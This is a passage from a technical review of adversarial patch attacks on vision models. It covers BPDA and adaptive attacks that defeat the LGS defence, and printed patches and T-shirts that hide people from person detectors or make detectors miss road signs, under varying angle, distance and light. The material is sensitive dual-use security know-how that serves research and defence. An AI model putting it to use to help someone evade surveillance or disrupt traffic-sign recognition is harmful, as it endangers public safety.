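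Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an obfuscated gradient. Their way round it is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter T in the forward pass, but in the backward pass replaces it with a similar function that has a usable derivative. If the filter's output resembles its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The loss gradient at the current picture x̂ is then

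$$\nabla_x f(T(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=T(\hat{x})}$$

where f is the network's loss. In practice, the attacker filters the picture, computes the loss gradient at the filtered version and applies it to the unfiltered one. In the example with eight levels, an attacker who wants a brighter pixel keeps raising 0.52 in small steps. Nothing happens until the value passes 0.643, when the output jumps to 0.714. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real filter. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and didn't work at all against another.

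"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks, which used BPDA and related techniques, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the broken defences was a set of filters that included JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and total variance minimisation, all of which also appear in the LGS comparison. Faint noise added to ImageNet pictures reduced accuracy with the strongest filter to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

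The identity function is only one option. Athalye and colleagues note that when a filter is smooth and differentiable, an attacker can often skip the replacement and differentiate the filter and the network together.

### The first test of LGS against BPDA

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS against BPDA. They computed LaVAN noise of 42 by 42 pixels for each of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, ignoring the filter in the backward pass. They used the same target label, noise position and number of steps for every defence.

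| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 18% |
| Digital watermarking | 25.6% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 73.3% |
| Median filter | 75% |
| Total variance minimisation | 78.1% |
| Three bits per colour | 83% |

The general-purpose filters failed against BPDA, much as its inventors would have expected. The median filter's failure was the most striking, since it had done fairly well against attackers who didn't know about it. LGS did far better than any of these filters and somewhat better than watermarking.

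Naseer and colleagues give two reasons why BPDA can do very little against LGS. A patch attacker can change only 2% of the pixels, whereas an attacker who adds faint noise can change all of them. LGS then suppresses the sharp detail in that small region almost to zero. They add that any defence protects less well as the patch grows.

Suppressing sharp detail must be why LGS beat JPEG compression, since the patch was the same small size in both tests. But this suppression only restricts an attacker whose patch stays sharp, and the rules of the attack don't require it to.

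### Differentiating the smoothing itself

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues attacked LGS by including the smoothing step in the backward pass instead of replacing it with the identity function, so the loss gradient accounted for how the filter responds to each pixel. Against the watermarking defence, they used BPDA with the identity function. They placed patches only in the corners of the image.

| Defence | Attacker | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
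|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the filter | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Includes the filter | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking | Ignores the filter | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking | Includes the filter | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These figures measure accuracy under attack, so they can't be compared directly with the 18% from the earlier test, which was the share of attacks that succeeded. That 18% was a good result for the defender, whereas having only 14% of pictures still labelled correctly is a very bad one. As a rough conversion, the fall from 78% to 14% means the informed attacker defeated about 82% of the pictures that had survived the uninformed one.

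The two experiments also differed in ways that favoured Chiang's group, which counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Naseer and colleagues aimed for a chosen one. This can't explain most of the gap, because any wrong label also counted for the uninformed attack in the same table, which left accuracy at 78%.

Chiang and colleagues also tried much smaller pictures, with patches allowed anywhere. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, a 5 by 5 pixel patch reduced accuracy to 0.4% without a defence. LGS raised that to 22.1% against an uninformed attacker, but only to 0.5% against an informed one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a 2 by 2 patch left accuracy at 80.1% without a defence and 90.0% with LGS. An informed attacker reduced accuracy with LGS to 60.7%, which is worse than having no defence. This may be because LGS darkens whole windows, so a tiny patch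 that lifts a window over the threshold could make the filter darken parts of the digit that the patch doesn't touch.

Each of Chiang's patches only had to work on one picture. Yu and colleagues tested universal patches, again with LGS included in both passes. The toaster patch's method cut accuracy to 1.0% on ResNet-50 and 1.2% on Inception v3, and LaVAN's method cut it to 0.6% and 1.7%. Without LGS, the attacks left accuracy at 0.3% or 0.4%, so LGS gave almost no protection. It helped a little on MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, where accuracy was about 11% with LGS and 5% without.

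Watermarking held up better in their tests, at about 32% on ResNet-50, although it lowered clean accuracy to 42.4%. They attacked it with the identity function, as Chiang's group had, but got a much weaker result. This may be partly because universal patches are harder to make. The identity function may also suit watermarking badly, since that filter turns pixels black too.

### What the identity function leaves out

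The product rule shows what an attacker loses by ignoring LGS in the backward pass. LGS multiplies each pixel by 1 − λḡ, where ḡ is the cleaned map of image gradients. Changing a pixel j therefore affects the output at a pixel i in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial x_j} = (1 - \lambda \bar{g}_i)\,[i = j] \;-\; \lambda\, x_i\, \frac{\partial \bar{g}_i}{\partial x_j}$$

The bracket [i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. The first term is the direct effect, reduced by the existing darkening. The second is the change in the darkening, since a new value at j alters the contrast around i. The identity function sets the first factor to 1 and drops the second term.

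Suppose a pixel of 0.5 has a darker neighbour of 0.2, their window passes the test, and ḡ at the pixel is the difference between the two. With λ = 2.3, the network receives 0.5 × (1 − 2.3 × 0.3) = 0.155. The attacker wants the network to receive a brighter value.

| Move | Pixel | Neighbour | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.155 |
| Brighten the pixel | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.048 |
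| Darken the pixel | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.216 |
| Brighten the neighbour | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.270 |

With the identity function, the derivative is 1 for the pixel and 0 for the neighbour, so the attacker brightens the pixel, which actually lowers its value after smoothing. The true derivatives are 0.31 − 1.15 = −0.84 for the pixel and +1.15 for the neighbour. When the loss gradient includes these, an attacker who follows it reduces the contrast between the two, and LGS lets more of the pattern through.

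BPDA's identity step assumes that T(x) ≈ x. This is roughly true for JPEG compression, but smoothing reduced the pixel in the example from 0.5 to 0.155. If the pixel starts above about 0.63, smoothing turns it completely black, yet an attacker using the identity approximation would still keep brightening it.

The true derivative can also fail to guide an attack. Once a pixel is fully black, small changes to it no longer alter its own output, so the derivative through that output is zero. An attack that starts from harsh noise could get stuck, unless neighbouring pixels that are only partly dark still pass a signal back. Starting from a smooth pattern avoids the problem, because LGS leaves smooth windows unchanged and the derivative there is 1.

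This account fits the gap between 18% success and 14% accuracy, but it is an inference from the formula, and neither group ran both attacks on the same pictures. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) offers some support from a different defence, which imitates how the eye samples a scene. An attack using the gradient of the full model always beat one using the identity function, though that comparison covered only two pictures, a panda and a frog.

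Identity BPDA can do real damage to LGS in face recognition. *RADAP* (2023) tested LGS on a network that recognises 100 people, first with an ordinary attack and then with identity BPDA. Accuracy fell from 47.26% under the ordinary attack to 18.09% under identity BPDA with a patch shaped like glasses, from 60.75% to 25.11% with a sticker, and from 13.35% to 0% with a patch shaped like a respirator. A likely reason is that this attack kept each pixel within 0.3 of the original face. Such patches contain less extreme contrast, so LGS probably changes them less and the assumption behind the identity function is more accurate.

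### The windows and the threshold

An attacker can't properly differentiate one step in LGS, the test that decides which windows to darken, because the output jumps at the threshold of 0.1.

The derivative exists everywhere else. In a window well above the threshold, an attack's small changes don't alter the decision to darken it, so the attacker can treat that decision as fixed and differentiate the darkening. In a window well below the threshold, LGS returns the pixels unchanged and the derivative is exactly 1. By contrast, reducing colours to eight levels gives nearly every pixel a derivative of zero. Chiang and colleagues say that the smoothing operator gave their attack enough gradient information despite the windowing and thresholding.

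The gradient doesn't capture the benefit of crossing the threshold, but it still tends to push the patch in that direction. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.8 in a window where ḡ is 0.12 throughout, the network receives 0.579. Lowering the contrast to just above 0.1 raises this to about 0.616, and the gradient reflects that improvement. One more small step takes the window below the threshold, and the value the network receives jumps to the full 0.8.

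A window of 225 pixels can contain 22 pixels at the maximum contrast and still fall below the threshold, so an attacker can keep some hard outlines in the patch.

An attacker could also exploit the normalisation. A single white dot on black inside the patch could shield it from smoothing just as a glint of sunlight would, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for one. This follows from the formula, but it is unclear from the published attacks how much they relied on it.

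### Are patches made for printing already smooth enough?

Patches made for printing tend to have coarse structure, which can pass the window test even if the attacker doesn't know about LGS. For example, if a patch has vertical stripes one pixel wide, with 70% of the strongest contrast in the picture, every pixel has a g of 0.7 and LGS turns the whole patch black. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, no window contains more than two edges, so the average g in a window is at most 2 × 0.7 / 15 = 0.093 and LGS leaves the stripes untouched.

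The total variation penalty that many printed attacks use should also make a patch harder for LGS to find. This is an inference, and some of the available measurements support it while others contradict it.

In favour, Yu and colleagues argue that a patch doesn't need sharp pixel variation to succeed. Cheng and Wang's smoother patches, which started from a picture instead of noise, also reached a lower loss than the noisy ones. *RADAP* adds some indirect evidence from two attacks that apply random changes to the picture while computing the patch, much as EOT does. Neither attack took LGS into account, yet with the respirator shape they left accuracy at 1.88% and 5.14%, against 13.35% for the basic attack. With the sticker they left it at 47.72% and 57.22%, against 60.75%. With the glasses there was hardly any difference. A third attack, with a better optimiser but no random changes, did worse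 against LGS than the basic one on all the shapes. Robustness to random changes seems to have helped more than a better optimiser, although smoothness may not be the reason.

Averaging over many views evidently doesn't make a patch smooth enough to escape LGS. The best evidence comes from patches of the toaster type, which attackers optimise over many sizes and angles. LGS stopped most of these in the original experiment. Cheng and Wang trained their own patches this way, 90 pixels wide on pictures 400 pixels wide, and tested LGS with λ = 3.5. On Inception v3, accuracy was 75.92% with the patch and 76.64% without it. On VGG16, it was 60.88% with the patch and 64.34% without it. Under attack without the filter, both networks had scored about 0.1%.

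However, Brown and colleagues hadn't optimised their toaster patch for printing, and all of these tests were digital. A fair test would print patches optimised with a strong penalty on total variation, photograph them at several distances and count the windows that exceed the threshold. Such patches seem more likely than not to trigger LGS less, but the size of the effect is unknown until someone runs that test.

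### Attempted repairs

Cheng and Wang combined LGS with a saliency map in two ways. The first, Saliency-map-based LGS, marks every pixel whose influence on the network's output is above average. It then shrinks the marked regions twice to remove stray pixels, grows them three times to fill holes, and applies LGS only inside them. The second, Weighted LGS, multiplies the contrast at each pixel by the pixel's normalised influence, so there is no hard boundary.

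At λ = 3.5, these were the results on VGG16 against patches from an uninformed attacker:

| Defence | No patch | 42-pixel patch | 52-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 64.28% | 62.32% | 59.26% | 54.10% |
| Saliency-map-based LGS | 68.20% | 66.50% | 63.10% | 57.08% |
| Weighted LGS | 65.42% | 54.36% | 63.08% | 50.12% |

The saliency-map-based version gained about three to four points in every column. Weighted LGS was more erratic. Under the largest patch at λ = 2.3, its accuracy was 46.30%, compared with 20.74% for plain LGS, but against the toaster-type patch on VGG16 its accuracy was only 24.02%. On Inception v3, where plain LGS already worked well, neither version improved much on it against LaVAN noise.

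Cheng and Wang tested both versions against an adaptive attack. They put the defence inside LaVAN's objective, kept all other training settings and tried to compute a new universal patch. The optimisation failed and set the patch to zero. They take this as evidence that plain LGS and both new versions remain robust against an informed attacker. They attribute the failure to the way the region darkened by the filter changes with the picture and the patch's position, so that the attack never settles on one pattern.

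A failed optimisation is weak evidence that a defence is strong. An attacker who knows about the filter can still use a patch computed without it, and the ordinary 60-pixel patch had already defeated plain LGS on VGG16 most of the time at λ = 2.3. If knowing more makes an attack worse, the attack is probably flawed. Athalye and colleagues list a similar warning sign, in which black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The universal patches of Yu and colleagues succeeded against plain LGS where this attack failed, so the failure doesn't show that plain LGS is strong. Cheng and Wang report no second attempt on the saliency-guided versions with another step size or starting pattern. An attacker could also try to keep the patch off the saliency map, as Subramanya and colleagues had done with Grad-CAM.

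*Defending Against Local Adversarial Attacks through Empirical Gradient Optimization* (Sun, Ma and Wang, October 2023) proposed a different repair, called LAAGO. It removes fine detail with a low-pass filter before suppressing the noise, and strengthens image gradients to bring out the features of the original object. For patches of 80 by 80 pixels, about 4% of the picture, the paper reports a 3.69% improvement in defence performance and a 0.3% loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

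Their abstract mentions no adaptive attack, and the low-pass filter probably wouldn't hinder one much. A blur is a weighted average, so an attacker can differentiate it exactly, and it removes little from a patch that is already smooth. The 3.69% is therefore best read as a gain against attackers who don't know about the defence, and LGS was already strongest against those attackers.

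## 2019 to 2026: printed patches on clothes and objects, measured over angle, distance and light

Almost all tests of LGS used digitally inserted patches. Over the same years, other researchers printed patches to hide people and road signs from object detectors, and some measured the angles and distances at which the patches stopped working.

### Hiding a person from a detector

Stop signs look much the same, so an attacker can design a pattern for a known background. People vary in build, clothing and pose, and have no fixed spot for a patch. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to hide people with a printed cardboard square, about 40 cm wide, that a person holds in front of the body.

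Their target was YOLOv2, which lays a grid over the picture and predicts five candidate boxes for every cell. A picture 416 pixels wide and high has 13 by 13 cells, so 845 candidate boxes. Each box gets an objectness score, which is the estimated probability that it contains any object at all, and a separate probability for each class, such as "person". The attack minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

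where the first two terms are versions of the non-printability score and total variation penalty from the work on glasses. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture. If three boxes on a person score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the gradient first pushes down the 0.9. Once that box drops below 0.7, the next one becomes the highest and the gradient moves on to it, so over many steps all three fall.

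To train the patch, Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch at a fixed position within each detected person's box. They varied its size, brightness and contrast at random, added noise and rotated it by up to 20 degrees either way. They also tried minimising the "person" probability, or the product of the two scores, instead of objectness. The table shows recall, the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected in digital tests:

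| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Minimises "person" probability | 77.58% |
| Minimises the product | 39.31% |
| Minimises objectness | 26.46% |

The 100% figure follows from using YOLOv2's own output as the correct boxes. Random noise hid 13% of people just by covering part of them, so the computed pattern accounts for about 61 points of the 74-point drop.

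Minimising the "person" probability worked badly because the detector tended to keep the box and change its label. One patch, trained to lower both the "person" and objectness scores, came to resemble a teddy bear and was labelled as one. That might be enough for an attacker who wants to avoid an alarm, but Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch should transfer poorly to detectors with no teddy bear class.

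They filmed people holding the printed board and report that it worked "quite well" when held in the right position, but they give no success rate. Digital results were a poor guide to how well printed patches worked. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a digital patch that reduced YOLO's mean average precision, a combined measure of detection accuracy, from 65.70% to 0.02%, and no printed patch in this section comes close to that.

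### From a board to a T-shirt

A board stays flat, but a shirt creases as its wearer walks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added creasing to the transformations used in EOT. They printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people walking in it and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. From these they fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for how far each point of the cloth moves in the image:

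$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1 \phi + a_2 \psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\| \hat{p}_i - p \|), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

Here φ and ψ are the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the p̂ᵢ are the tracked corners. One copy of the formula gives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. The first three terms shift and stretch the pattern evenly. With a₀ = 2, a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0, these terms move a point 50 pixels across by 7 pixels and a point 100 pixels across by 12. The sum adds the bending, with a weight cᵢ for each corner. Training warped the pattern with formulas fitted to real frames, so the pattern was optimised with the creases it would have on a moving body.

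They printed 960 colours on a shirt and fitted an equation that predicts the printed colour from the requested one, instead of using a non-printability score.

In the physical tests, two or three people walked together and one of them wore the printed shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found the person in ordinary clothes. The second condition helps exclude frames in which the detector performed badly in general. For comparison, Xu and colleagues also printed shirts with two other patterns, one made with the method of Thys and colleagues and one made with their own method but without the creasing.

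| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New method, no creasing | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New method, with creasing | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Every pattern was less effective in the physical test, but the ranking stayed the same, unlike in the 2016 experiment with printed noise. Modelling the creases made the patterns about 20 points more effective on film against each detector.

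The absolute rates depend on a detection threshold that favours the shirts. Xu and colleagues counted a person as detected only at a score of 0.7 or more, whereas Thys and colleagues used 0.4, so a wearer who scored 0.6 would count as hidden in the first study but detected in the second. The shirts also worked mainly against the detector they were designed for. In digital tests, a shirt designed for one detector fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames.

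The creased pattern worked well up to about 20 degrees from head-on and 4 metres from the camera. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern turned out of sight, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. The success rate was 63% when the wearer ran in place and 32% when they sat, which hid part of the shirt.

Against YOLOv2, the shirt's success rate was 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. Xu and colleagues suggest that changes in light contributed to the gap, but the outdoor videos also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of light. In separate tests, the same shirt's success rate also varied by location: it was 65% in a car park and 54% at a busy crossroads.

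### What distance and turning do to a 40 cm patch

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 40 cm patch spans 1,000 × 0.4 / 5 = 80 pixels at 5 metres. Turning it 60 degrees halves its width in the image and leaves its height roughly the same.

| Distance | Facing the camera | Turned 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels | 40 × 80 = 3,200 pixels |
| 10 m | 40 × 40 = 1,600 pixels | 20 × 40 = 800 pixels |
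| 20 m | 20 × 20 = 400 pixels | 10 × 20 = 200 pixels |

Software often shrinks the frame before the detector receives it. If the width drops from 1,920 to 416 pixels, the patch at 20 metres is about 4 pixels across, compared with 32 for a grid cell in YOLOv2, and can keep very little of its computed pattern.

As a person wearing a patch walks away from the camera, the patch and the person shrink together, so the patch covers the same share of the body and loses only detail. But when the person turns sideways, a flat patch narrows much faster than the body does, so it covers less of the person and the detector sees more of the outline it normally relies on.

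Perspective matters most at close range. When a patch is turned by 60 degrees and its centre is 5 metres away, its near edge is 83 pixels tall and its far edge is 77. At 1 metre, the edges are 484 and 341 pixels tall. Training a patch only with rotations in the image plane and changes of size therefore prepares it reasonably well for the distant view, apart from the narrowing caused by the turn, but not for the close one.

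### Light as a gain and an offset

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, model the effect of light on a patch with two numbers:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

The gain α changes the contrast and the offset β changes the brightness. To estimate them for a photographed road sign, Hingun and colleagues set β to the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 20th percentile is 0.15 and the 80th is 0.55, then β = 0.15 and α = 0.40. A black cell in the patch becomes 0.15, a white one becomes 0.55, and the pattern loses 60% of its contrast.

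To check the model, the researchers photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patch with the rendered one in all 44 pairs. The typical error was 0.11, or about 28 levels in 255 if the values run from 0 to 1, so the match is useful but far from exact. Because the same two numbers apply to red, green and blue, the model can't represent coloured light.

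A shadow across half the patch gives each half a different gain. With gains of 1 and 0.5, a uniform grey area of 0.6 becomes 0.6 on one side and 0.3 on the other, which creates an edge that the attacker didn't design. Glare acts as a large offset in one spot, which can push the values there past the maximum. Automatic exposure changes the gain. Suppose the camera adjusts each frame to an average brightness of 0.4. If a dark lorry lowers the average to 0.2, the camera doubles the gain, and patch values of 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.6 and 1, the maximum. None of the four tests below measures the effect of glare or automatic exposure separately.

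### A thousand photographs by volunteers

For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places. The collection has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, each 10 inches across and printed on matte card. The patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. There is one round and one square patch for each combination of ten objects and three detectors. They trained the patches with EOT over all rotations in the image plane and over sizes from 5% to 50% of the image.

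| Detector attacked | Target object reported, digital | Target object reported, photographed | Any object reported, digital | Any object reported, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The rates for "any object" probably overstate the attack's effect. In the digital tests, detectors often labelled the square patches as kites and the round ones as doughnuts. An ordinary colourful card might produce some of the same errors, but the experiment didn't include one as a control.

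Much of the drop in success rate from digital to photographed patches comes from patch size rather than from printing, angle and light. Most photographed patches filled only about 2% of the image, which is below the range used in training, while the digital ones filled 5% to 25%. Among patches that covered less than 10% of the image, a group that includes nearly 94% of the photographs, the success rate for Faster R-CNN was higher in photographs (15%) than in digital images (7%). For SSD it was 1% in photographs and 3% in digital images, and for RetinaNet it was 1% and 5%.

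The volunteers in *APRICOT* photographed patches from different angles, indoors and outdoors, and at different times of day, but Braunegg and colleagues compared results only by angle, which annotators estimated by eye afterwards. For patches aimed at Faster R-CNN, the target object was detected in 21% of photographs taken within 5 degrees of head-on and in 16% of those taken between 5 and 45 degrees. It was never detected beyond 45 degrees, but there were only nine such photographs.

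### Patches rendered on real road signs

*REAP* contains far more pictures, but its main test used digital patches instead of printed ones. Hingun and colleagues rendered a patch onto each of 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world, matching the sign's perspective and lighting. They computed one patch for each type of sign, with full access to the detector, and tested it on many other signs of that type. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch.

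They compared this with the kind of test common in earlier work, which pastes an artificial sign onto a photograph, rotates it slightly and leaves its lighting unchanged. These are the success rates with signs grouped into 11 shapes and sizes:

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN, artificial | Faster R-CNN, realistic | YOLOF, artificial | YOLOF, realistic | DINO, artificial | DINO, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
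| One, 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. Their results for the smallest patch support this, but the largest patches still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those are about as big as the stickers Eykholt's group had used on stop signs, so *REAP* broadly supports the earlier success at that size. People can easily notice a pair of large stickers, though that may not deter an attacker.

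Viewpoint and light both vary across the photographs, and because the patches are rendered, Hingun and colleagues could also switch each effect off. Without the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective changed the results much less. Light therefore seems to matter more than perspective on these signs, but the comparison is limited. Hingun and colleagues compared a patch with realistic contrast to one brighter than anything around it, rather than measuring one patch from noon to dusk. The signs also mostly face the road, so the photographs may contain few steep angles.

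Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from pictures that contain patches, greatly reduced the smallest patch's success rate, to 5.1% for Faster R-CNN and 0.1% for DINO. The DINO result is odd because the trained detector found more signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned to recognise the patches. They then computed a new patch for each sign, which raised the success rates to 16.0% and 2.7%. They call for more research before anyone relies on the defence.

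### A screen and a cardboard celebrity

Cameras lose fine detail at a distance, so Bagley and colleagues built patches out of superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that share one colour. After each change to the patch, a clustering algorithm redraws the groups and gives every pixel its group's average colour. To train through this step, the method gives each pixel the average of the loss gradients in its group. If a group has four pixels with gradients of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, each pixel receives 0.1, so the whole group changes together.

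In digital tests, the better of their two patches reduced YOLOv2's average precision on people to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the patch of Thys and colleagues and 92.23% for random noise. Applying the clustering only after training gave a weaker patch, which reduced average precision to 30.64%.

For the physical test, they placed a flat screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. A screen can show each patch in exactly the same position, which someone swapping prints by hand can't do. They varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres, the horizontal angle up to 45 degrees either way and the vertical angle up to 20 degrees. The room's lighting stayed constant, so the test covers only changes in distance and angle.

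The superpixel patches lowered the detection score more than the older patch at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but the score sometimes jumped from one distance to the next. Bagley and colleagues describe performance as "erratic" and suspect that camera losses and ambient light contributed. The results only roughly matched their expectation that attacks would be strongest head-on and weaken steadily to both sides. Some patches still worked at the most extreme angles.

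The screen and the flat cardboard figure may have helped the patches. A screen produces its own light, so it keeps more of its contrast in a dim room than paper does. A flat figure narrows along with the patch when it turns, so the patch keeps covering the same share of it. With real people, both the new patch and the older one failed in most cases where the person moved or turned. Bagley and colleagues also tried a physical black-box attack, against detectors they hadn't used in training, and write that the results were not good enough to report.

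### One fixed patch in a reconstructed scene

A photograph records one distance and one angle, and photographing the same patch from hundreds of positions takes a lot of work. In May 2026, Yuan and Zhang proposed *AdvScene*, which instead reconstructs the scene in three dimensions using Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as a cloud of soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. Software computes the cloud from ordinary photographs and can then draw the scene from new positions. To add a patch, *AdvScene* recolours the blobs on the object's surface and attaches many small new ones to reproduce the pattern's detail.

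To check the method against real photographs, they first printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each from about 300 positions. They then rendered the reconstructed scene from the same positions and compared how often a classifier returned the attacker's label in the photographs and the renderings. They also tested the usual shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it onto the picture.

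| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
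| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The printed patch almost never worked at steep angles from less than a metre away, while the pasted one seemed to work 60% of the time. *AdvScene* correctly predicted this failure, but it overestimated the printed patch's success rate by 15 to 17 points at over 3 metres. Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% overall agreement with the photographs, but that figure compares only the two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

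The printed patch's best result in the table, 66.89%, came at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres. It seems unlikely that stepping back a metre turns near-certain failure into that result. The two groups may contain different mixes of objects, and the figures aren't broken down by object, so they are weak evidence for any exact angle limit.

Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 views of each. They kept the patch fixed and varied the camera's position, direction and zoom, but not the light. Success was highest near the view used to compute the patch and usually fell as the camera moved away from it. Tilting the camera sideways, which rotates the picture without changing the patch's shape, mattered much less. In the driving scenes, the effect often depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a sign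 on one side and moving one way makes the view of the sign more slanted.

Each patch was optimised from a single view of a single scene. On a similar object elsewhere, it succeeded hardly more often than no patch. A patch trained on many scenes, like the toaster sticker, might work over a wider range than these results suggest.

### How an average hides a bad angle

The overall success rate of 45.26% obscures the 0.19% rate for one group of views. An average also depends on which views the experimenter collected. Only 15 of the *APRICOT* photographs (1.5%) show a patch at more than 45 degrees, so complete failure or complete success at those angles would change the overall rate for *APRICOT* by at most 1.5 percentage points.

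The same thing can happen while the attacker computes the patch. EOT maximises the average logarithm of the target's probability, which penalises failures but doesn't rule them out. Suppose training covers ten angles. One pattern has a probability of 0.99 at nine of them and 0.05 at the tenth, and another has 0.70 at all ten. The average logarithms are −0.31 and −0.36, so the pattern that fails at one angle scores higher under EOT. The average doesn't include angles outside the training range.

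An attacker who wants a patch to work from every angle can optimise it for the worst angle. Xu and colleagues optimised for the worst case across detectors rather than angles. In digital tests, averaging over two detectors produced a shirt that succeeded in 60% of frames against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. Giving more weight to whichever detector was harder to fool changed the rates to 53% and 47%. The same approach would work for angles, presumably with a similar drop in success at the easy ones. Sharma and colleagues describe a different solution, a screen that switches between patches as the camera's position changes.

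### How much of this is due to EOT?

Yuan and Zhang tested EOT by training patches with different amounts of it. Without EOT, a patch had almost no success away from its original view. Rotations up to 5 degrees and size changes of 5% helped only slightly. Rotations up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original widened the working range substantially, and wider ranges brought no consistent gain. Most of the benefit came from these geometric changes, as patches trained only with blur, noise and compression failed almost everywhere. The total variation penalty and non-printability score made little difference to where a patch worked.

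EOT therefore explains much of why printed patches survive a change of view, but only for the kinds of change the attacker includes in training. Both new T-shirt patterns used it, and the one trained without creasing did about 20 points worse on film. EOT also can't recover pixels the camera never recorded, which is why steep angles, long distances and a hand or table in front of the pattern remain difficult. Within those limits, patches have worked fairly well under rotation in the image plane and moderate turns, up to roughly 20 degrees for the shirts. Xu and colleagues found that their shirt still worked in 59% of frames with new people in new places.

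There is less evidence that EOT helps with changes in light. Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes of three strengths while computing their patches, and the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed stayed between 15.4% and 16.1%. Their training signs probably already had realistic lighting, so the colour changes may have had little to add. Patches are weaker under realistic lighting than when pasted in at full contrast, but these experiments don't show how well the same printed patch works as the sun moves, a shadow crosses it or the camera changes its exposure.

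## 2020 to 2026: defences that come with a proof

LGS seemed to work until someone found a better attack, and the same could happen to any defence supported only by tests against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof. For a picture with a known label, the proof shows that the defended model will still return the correct label after an attacker adds any patch up to a stated size, anywhere in the picture and with any pixel values. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeds.

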